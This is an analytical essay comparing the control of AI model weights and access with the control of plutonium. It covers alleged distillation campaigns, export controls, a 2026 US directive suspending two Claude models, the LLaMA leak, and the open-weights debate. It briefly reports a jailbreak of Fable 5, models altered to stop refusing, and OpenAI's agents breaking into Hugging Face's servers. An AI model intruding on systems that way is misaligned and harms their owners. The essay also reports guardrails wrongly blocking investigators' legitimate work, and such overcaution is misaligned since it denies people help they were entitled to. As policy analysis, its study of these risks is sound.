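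Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using it without permission to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost needed to develop them. A teacher model can also supply tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student model's attempts. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

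### What the student does not get

The student model improves mainly in the subjects its developer asked the teacher about. A million answers about programming will improve its programming much more than its medical knowledge or its Portuguese. It can also pick up the teacher's mistakes, and a small student may be unable to match a much larger teacher's abilities.

The volume of text is also small compared with a training run. One of Anthropic's allegations involves 28.8 million exchanges, which would contain 28.8 billion tokens if each averaged 1,000 tokens of output. A training run on 10 trillion tokens would use about 350 times as many. Even if the exchanges were ten times longer, they would contain less than 3 per cent as many tokens as the training run. A distiller therefore still needs ordinary training data, staff and enough accelerators to train the student model. Anthropic says that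 large-scale extraction requires advanced chips.

The text is cheap, however. At $25 per million tokens, a typical output price for a leading closed-weight model, 28.8 billion tokens would cost $720,000. If those tokens replace months of trial and error late in training, their value is far out of proportion to their number.

Anthropic thinks that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's guardrails. This is plausible because the distiller chooses the questions and has little reason to collect refusals. The distiller could add its own guardrails, but anyone who downloaded the student model's weights could remove them.

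People can also easily overestimate how closely a student model matches its teacher. In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillers could release products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Moonshot AI claims its Kimi K3 model is on a par with Claude Fable 5. Critics immediately accused the company of distilling Western models. But Kimi K3 did much worse than the most capable American models in the British and American cyber tests, so if Moonshot did distil those models, it did not obtain an equivalent for cyber tasks.

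### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had broken its terms of service.

Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. According to the report on Euronext, Anthropic told them that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter as calling this "the largest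 known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The operators allegedly targeted Claude's software engineering, its ability to act on its own and its performance on long tasks.

Anthropic raised its figures again in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the numbers. This table sets them beside the earlier ones; all are Anthropic's allegations:

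| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | February |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | September |
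| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July | September |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count the same activity twice. The second is more than five times the first, either because the activity grew in June and July or because Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's step-by-step reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which brought its September list to seven companies.

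On 8 September 2026 the NSA issued an advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The models allegedly distilled include some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5.

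The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies think the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but not necessarily at the government's direction. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because they say it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Alibaba had not immediately responded to questions about the June letter either, and it did not reply to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at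 SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later. Tian described distillation as a standard industry technique for compressing models and accused Anthropic of trying to protect a monopoly.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to penalise them and tighten chip controls. The agencies have different interests and sources, but they may have relied partly on the American developers' data, so their advisory is only partly independent confirmation.

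Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models learned. A fair test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training included Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could run it. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Tian's point that distillation is common is not a defence against the charge of using fraudulent accounts, but the practice makes it hard to tell how much of a student model's ability came from an unauthorised teacher model.

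Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can switch to the newest model as soon as it goes on sale, while someone who stole a model's weights has only the version they copied.

### Why guarding the file does not stop distillation

Egress limits and stricter guarding of the weights do not help against distillation, because it uses the ordinary output that the developer has to let through to customers. At 4 bytes per token, the 28.8 billion tokens in the example come to about 115 gigabytes of text.

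Export law may not apply to querying a model over the internet. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that doing so "is not exporting the model". He thought the accusations against Alibaba could help the Remote Access Security Act move forward in Congress.

Developers' remaining options are controls on customers and outputs. Anthropic says it has built software to recognise suspicious patterns of use, tightened identity checks and started sharing information with other developers. The agencies also suggest quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a provider would also give worse answers to ordinary customers it suspected by mistake, and they could not find out. This is a serious drawback, particularly since legitimate researchers also send large numbers of similar questions and could be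 mistaken for distillers.

A developer could stop distillation by outsiders completely by selling no access to a model, but it would also give up the revenue.

### How fast the cost of training falls

A rival can train an equivalent model without seeing the original's answers, and the computation this requires falls every year. Researchers find better model designs, training procedures and ways to choose training data, so the same result takes fewer arithmetic operations, a trend called algorithmic progress. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further.

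Plutonium production has no counterpart to this. Making an atom of plutonium-239 takes one neutron and one atom of uranium-238, as it did in 1945. Engineers can waste fewer neutrons, but no discovery will let them produce 8 kg of plutonium with a ninth of the neutrons.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because they measure different things:

- Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting standard texts had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of about 3 a year.
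- Epoch AI later estimated a factor of about 6 a year from its index of many tests. This covers what models can do as well as how well they predict text.
- A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16 to 60 times a year for catching up, meaning the fall in the computation needed for a given ability after some model has first reached it.

The last estimate bears most directly on how soon others can match a guarded model. It is also the least certain, because it depends heavily on the few models that reached each level with the fewest resources. Some of those may have learned from a stronger model's outputs, in which case the estimate includes part of the effect of distillation.

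Suppose a frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. After two years at a factor of 3, an equivalent would need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The table extends this to the other estimates. It also gives the training time on 4,000 accelerators, the number that Mistral used for Large 4, on the assumption that each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

| Yearly factor | Operations needed after two years | Time on 4,000 accelerators |
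|---|---|---|
| No progress | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |
| 3 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 161 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 40 days |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 6 days |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 10 hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because a rate estimated from a few rapid cases probably does not continue for two years. But even under the lowest estimate, a run that a company with 4,000 accelerators could not sensibly attempt would take it less than six months. These figures cover only the final run, and the failed experiments before it can add a great deal of computation.

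### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Others benefit from algorithmic progress only if they know the better methods, so developers might try to keep the methods secret along with the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines how difficult this would be. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better.

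Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and someone can pass one on in a conversation or by leaving a screen visible. An egress limit is nearly useless for protecting insights, because even at 1 megabit a second, a one-kilobyte note explaining a training method would get out in less than a hundredth of a second.

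Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights and five levels of protection, modelled on RAND's levels for weights. The experts they consulted thought that human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff or procedures were highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including the weakest. An employee may accidentally reveal something useful at a conference. The main defence is to divide knowledge among staff so that few know a complete method, but researchers work faster when they can discuss their results. At the two highest levels of protection, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help.

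The study recommends the lower levels as ordinary good practice and does not conclude that secrecy is hopeless. Secrecy could also slow outsiders below the historical rates, since much of the progress those rates measure came from published methods. But anyone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods from them, so guarding the weights also helps protect those methods.

### How much time guarding buys

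The wait for an equivalent depends on how much computation a rival has. If it can afford only 1/*k* of what the original took, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* a year, the wait in years is:

*t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *r*

| Yearly factor | Wait with a tenth of the computation | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
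| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

These waits apply to developers who train a model independently, without a teacher model. Distillation can shorten them for the skills a distiller concentrates on, if the teacher model's developer sells access to that model.

Guarding weights causes the least delay for another leading developer. Such a company has comparable chips and staff and is usually only months behind, so stealing the weights would save it one training run and perhaps reveal some methods. Large Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, but they can train their own models and, if the allegations are right, have also distilled American ones. Strict protection probably delays them by months too, or by somewhat more than a year for abilities that distillation transfers poorly.

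A criminal group or a small state with no AI industry could not train a frontier model even if training took a hundredth of the original computation. Guarding the weights keeps the model from these groups until someone else publishes an equally capable one, which at present probably takes less than a year. If the developers able to match the frontier stopped publishing their weights, guarding would work for years.

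Guarding the weights protects a model more if its developer has never offered it to customers, because outsiders have none of its answers to train on. They would have to train their own model, use leaked methods or steal the weights.

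## Withholding, sharing and recalling

Owners of plutonium and developers of AI models also have to decide how to share with people they want to help. They can hand over the plutonium or the model weights, supply only what these produce, or place them with a custodian. Their choice determines how much they can take back if they regret sharing.

### Electricity and fuel in place of plutonium

A country that wants nuclear power can import electricity, or run its own reactor on low-enriched uranium fuel from abroad. The fuel is indirect-use material when it arrives, but the reactor makes plutonium in it, so some suppliers take the spent fuel back. Russia agreed in 2005 to fuel Iran's Bushehr reactor on condition that Iran return the spent fuel, with the plutonium in it.

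Supplying fresh mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) is a less complete substitute for handing over plutonium, because the plutonium in it is still separated. One assembly for a pressurised-water reactor contains roughly 30 kg of plutonium, or nearly four significant quantities. A thief would have to move more than half a tonne and extract the plutonium chemically, but the fuel contains no fission products whose radiation would prevent handling. The IAEA therefore estimates the conversion time for fresh MOX in weeks rather than months.

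Fuel suppliers can stop deliveries, though this works slowly. In 1963 the United States promised to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur in India. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and in 1978 Congress placed restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their facilities. American deliveries ended, and France took over in 1982. A reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, and its owner can store more, which gives the owner time to find another supplier. After the cut-off, India also still had the spent fuel, including the plutonium in it.

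Countries that fear being cut off from nuclear fuel have a reason to build their own enrichment plants. To reduce that fear, the IAEA has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member state can buy from it if its supply fails for exceptional reasons.

### Depositing plutonium with the IAEA

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would store and protect fissile material contributed by governments. The statute of the IAEA, which opened in 1957, includes part of this idea. Article XII.A.5 lets the agency require a state whose project it assists or safeguards to deposit any plutonium beyond what the state needs for research or reactors. The stated purpose is to prevent stockpiling. The agency must return the plutonium promptly when the state requests it for a permitted use.

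The IAEA has never used this power. Between 1978 and 1982 a group of government experts tried to design an international plutonium storage system based on it, but they disagreed about the conditions for release. If the agency had to return plutonium whenever the owner named a peaceful use, the system would add little to ordinary inspections. If the agency could refuse, countries planning breeder reactors would depend on its approval for their fuel. The group finished with several alternative schemes and did not agree on any of them.

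Nine states settled for much less in 1997, when they agreed on guidelines for managing plutonium. Each keeps its own stock and is meant to declare the amount every year, though China's last declaration was for 2016 and the United States submitted none for 2023. According to IPFM, only about 146 of the 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024 are under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. International inspectors don't check the other 232 tonnes or so, though states have made various promises not to use that plutonium for military purposes.

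International storage could still reduce the amount of plutonium a state holds at home, which declarations cannot do. A state that deposited 5 tonnes abroad would have to get the plutonium back from the custodian before it could use it in weapons.

### Japan's plutonium in Britain

Japan has ended up with a similar arrangement through commercial contracts. Its electricity companies sent spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, and about 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium is still there. The 21.7 tonnes in Britain, about 2,700 significant quantities, belong to Japanese companies, but British guards protect them and Japan could not use them without British cooperation. A table of stocks by owner therefore greatly overstates how much plutonium Japan could reach quickly.

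Shipping Japan's plutonium home from Britain would be difficult. In the winter of 1992–93, the ship *Akatsuki Maru* carried about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium from France to Japan with an armed escort, and several countries along possible routes objected. With loads of that size, moving the plutonium from Britain would take 15 voyages. Japan has since received its plutonium as MOX fuel, but Britain no longer has a plant to make it. Since 2011 the British government has offered to take ownership of foreign plutonium in the country on acceptable commercial terms.

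Suppliers can sometimes recover plutonium they have handed over. In 2016 Japan sent the United States 331 kg of plutonium from a research facility. Britain, the United States and France had supplied it decades earlier. The return took two years from its announcement and needed Japan's consent, since no supplier could have disabled the material remotely. But once the ships had left, Japan had 331 kg less plutonium, and a supplier could confirm that by weighing what arrived.

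### A model's answers without its weights

A developer can let people use a model through an interface, often called an API, without giving them the weights. The customer's software sends a question with a key that identifies the account. The developer's server checks the key, runs the model, and sends back the answer, and it may filter both the question and the answer. To cut someone off, the developer sets the server to reject their key. This takes seconds and doesn't need the recipient's cooperation, unlike the return of plutonium.

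The same arrangement lets the developer see some of what customers are doing. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its guardrails. A developer could not have done this if its model ran on the users' own hardware.

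Developers cannot recall answers they have already sent, and a rival may have used them to train its own model by distillation. A determined customer can also get around a ban by returning under another name. Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba involve almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Even so, a supplier of answers keeps much more control than a supplier of reactor fuel.

### The American control on closed weights

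US export law has begun to deal with both ways of sharing a model. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

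On 4,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run would reach the threshold after:

10²⁶ ÷ (4,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

The rule did not apply to published weights, because American export rules generally exempt published information. It also exempted closed-weight models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there was little point in restricting them when anyone could download a better model. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to place its weights on a single server abroad, but not to publish them. The exemption for published weights makes sense given the limits of what export law can enforce, but it left the decision to publish, which is the hardest kind of transfer to reverse, entirely to the developer.

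Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, describes the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of non-enforcement. The two descriptions are compatible because BIS announced that it would publish the formal rescission later and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The control on weights therefore never had any practical effect.

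### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department next intervened on 12 June 2026, when its secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Lutnick required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

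Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. That evening, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice. The order also applied to its own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails, for Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. It objected that this was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

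The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the jailbreak was. According to Mayer Brown, public reports described a more alarming method that gave users access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Dawn reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

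Lutnick's order required a licence for the models themselves, not specifically for their weights. It would certainly have covered sending the weights abroad, but in practice it stopped access to the models. Mayer Brown considers both steps new. The department had not previously treated a model, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled item, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubt the bureau already has it.

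The Harvard Law Review essay also points out that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if someone "releases" it. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The order therefore had a much stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights than for covering its customers.

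The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that a skilled programmer can also partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet giving a foreigner the program does not count as this kind of export. That is a good argument about the existing rules, but it is less convincing as a guide to what the rules should be, because American agencies allege that Chinese companies have distilled models on an industrial scale.

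The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but the withdrawal left open whether access to a model counts as an export.

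The episode shows that a developer can recall a closed-weight model worldwide in a few hours. An owner of plutonium could not do the same with material it had handed over, and no government could do it with Kimi K3 now that Moonshot has published the weights.

### What a country loses by relying on access

Customers outside the United States lost two of the most capable models for almost three weeks because of a dispute that did not involve their governments. If reactor fuel deliveries stop, a country can keep generating electricity for a year, but nobody can stockpile access to a model. Hospitals, banks or ministries that had built their work around Fable 5 would have had to change models immediately.

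Contracts with several American companies would not have removed the risk. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners that month under pressure from the same administration. A better backup would be an open-weight model that the country had already downloaded and could run on its own servers. No foreign government could switch it off, though it would be some months behind the best models and the idle servers would cost money.

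Dependence has drawbacks even when access continues. Customers have to send their questions to the provider, and Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Customers also cannot modify the weights or decide which questions the model should refuse. These limits affected Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. According to CBS News, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attack, but the models' guardrails misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

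Countries have to weigh these losses against having no frontier model at all. Most cannot train one, and access gives them nearly all of the everyday benefit. But the risk of a sudden cut-off is a strong reason for a country to keep a model it controls for tasks it could not interrupt, such as defending its networks.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A government can also obtain a copy of a closed-weight model and run it itself. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and their planned work includes studying how plutonium ages.

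Venado runs the model on its own chips, so the laboratory's machines must hold a copy of the weights. Los Alamos did not say in its announcement how the copy got there, whether it was encrypted or who was allowed to duplicate it. The public record is good evidence that OpenAI placed weights with a state, but it contains little about the terms.

Los Alamos's copy of OpenAI's o3 resembles Japan's plutonium in Britain only in that the owner and the holder are different. Japan cannot use its plutonium while Britain has it, but OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 and went on selling access to it, while Los Alamos can use its copy too. Depositing weights with an international agency would likewise not prevent stockpiling, because the depositor would still have a copy.

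OpenAI did give up the control that comes with an interface. A developer cannot monitor a model on a classified network or switch it off remotely, as it can with one on its own servers. OpenAI said it would review proposed uses and provide security-cleared researchers to advise on safety, but these promises depend on the government's cooperation and may not survive a serious disagreement. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) describes how the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on certain guardrails for the military use of its AI. A government that already had the weights could try to remove the guardrails itself, leaving the developer to rely on its contract and the courts.

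A neutral custodian might still be useful as a backup. It could keep a copy of a model's weights and run the model for customers if the developer went bankrupt or a government cut those customers off without good reason. This would be more like the IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan than like plutonium storage, but it would create another copy that could be stolen.

### Why Meta could not recall LLaMA

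Once a copy has reached the public, nobody can enforce its return. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them.

The link used BitTorrent, a system for sharing files without a central server. It divides a file into pieces, and anyone who has downloaded some pieces can send them to others. The recipient's computer checks each piece against a hash to confirm that it is correct. The four LLaMA models took up about 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Once a few people had the whole set, deleting the original upload would not have stopped others from downloading it.

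Meta asked websites to remove copies and download links, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Within days a programmer had released software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 training the smallest model to follow instructions, using examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. They put a demonstration online but soon took it down, partly because of safety concerns. They could do this because it ran on a server they controlled. Other people used the published examples and the leaked weights to make similar models.

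In July 2023 Meta dropped its restrictions and published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak of LLaMA caused no known catastrophe, and the model is far weaker than today's free models. The leak is still good evidence of what would happen to a more dangerous model, because the way LLaMA spread did not depend on its being weak.

The difficulty grows with the number of people who have a copy. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked. The probability that every copy disappears is:

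0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Even with compliance this close to perfect, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy of the weights survives, and a single copy may preserve all of the danger. A nearly complete recall of plutonium still removes nearly all the danger. If the recall of Japan's 331 kg had missed 1 per cent, 3.3 kg would have stayed behind, less than half a significant quantity.

Modified copies make a search even harder. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated", which describes models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Each altered version has a different hash from the original.

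### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, American officials considered restricting open-weight models from China, including by imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley because the model performed nearly as well as leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

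Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026) and more than 70 after the first weekend. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir signed, as did Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed-weight models, but Anthropic did not.

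The companies argue that open weights let universities and small firms use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep their data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider. The companies also argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed-weight models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they do not think this justifies a ban.

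Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that such models were a public good if they lacked dangerous abilities. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to act against large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

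Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make guardrails easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He does not claim that current open-weight models can do this. He wants each model tested before release to find out whether it can.

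Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, thinks this concern is misplaced. He considers AI potentially very dangerous but regards open weights as the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company, when staff are testing a new model or someone with early access makes a mistake. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents supports this prediction. But it does not show that publishing the same models would have been safer, because many more people could then have caused such an accident.

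The Hugging Face case is also the best evidence for the companies' claim about defence. Its investigators had an urgent and legitimate need that the closed-weight models refused to meet. A closed-weight model with fewer restrictions would have served them equally well, if its developer had approved them in advance. The case therefore supports giving capable models to defenders more clearly than it supports giving them to everyone.

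Companies on both sides of the dispute have a financial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent out the hardware, and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones. Each side's arguments have to be judged on their merits. Both sides agree that nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The same test result should not always lead to the same decision for open-weight and closed-weight models. If testers underestimate a closed-weight model, its developer can add guardrails or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, and other people can train it further until it can do more than the testers measured. Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike is reasonable, but a developer should need stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before selling access to the model.

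### Tiers of release

Many proposals allow for degrees of openness between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Özcan and colleagues, for example, recommend that the degree of openness depend on a risk assessment and on demonstrated safety. In an early form of staged release, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse before each new release.

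The tiers differ mainly in how much the developer can take back:

| Who gets what | What the recipient can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Approved partners get access | Use the model, perhaps with fewer guardrails | Future access |
| The public gets access | Use the model within its guardrails | Future access |
| A chosen organisation gets a copy of the weights | Run the model on its own machines | Whatever the recipient agrees to delete |
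| The public gets the weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing |

American practice in 2026 has mostly used the top two rows of the table. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of partners to find and repair flaws in critical software, and later released Fable 5 to the public with stricter guardrails. Fable passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to show models with advanced cyber abilities to the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. Compliance is voluntary, but the government's list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 later that month was mandatory. Tech Policy Press criticises export controls as a blunt tool for such decisions.

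Under tiered release, whoever chooses the partners can exclude organisations that need the model. The US government approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, but a hospital in Kenya or Brazil may need to repair the same software and have nobody to ask for access. If governments choose partners in secret, the approved companies also gain an advantage over their competitors. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems, though foreign applicants would still depend on American goodwill.

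A developer can move down the table at any time but cannot move up from the last row. Starting with restricted access therefore preserves every option while defenders repair their systems. It also delays the benefits of open weights, and the delay achieves less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier in general and up to seven months behind in cyber tasks, so a developer acting alone can delay open access to frontier capabilities by only months. A longer delay would require the developers of the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, to wait as well. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on tests for biological risks, because a pandemic would harm it too.

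Developers may also find ways to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which could presumably let a developer remove one part of a model and publish the rest. The method would have to withstand attempts to train the missing ability back in. If it worked, countries could have a model that nobody could switch off, and its developer would have less reason to recall it.
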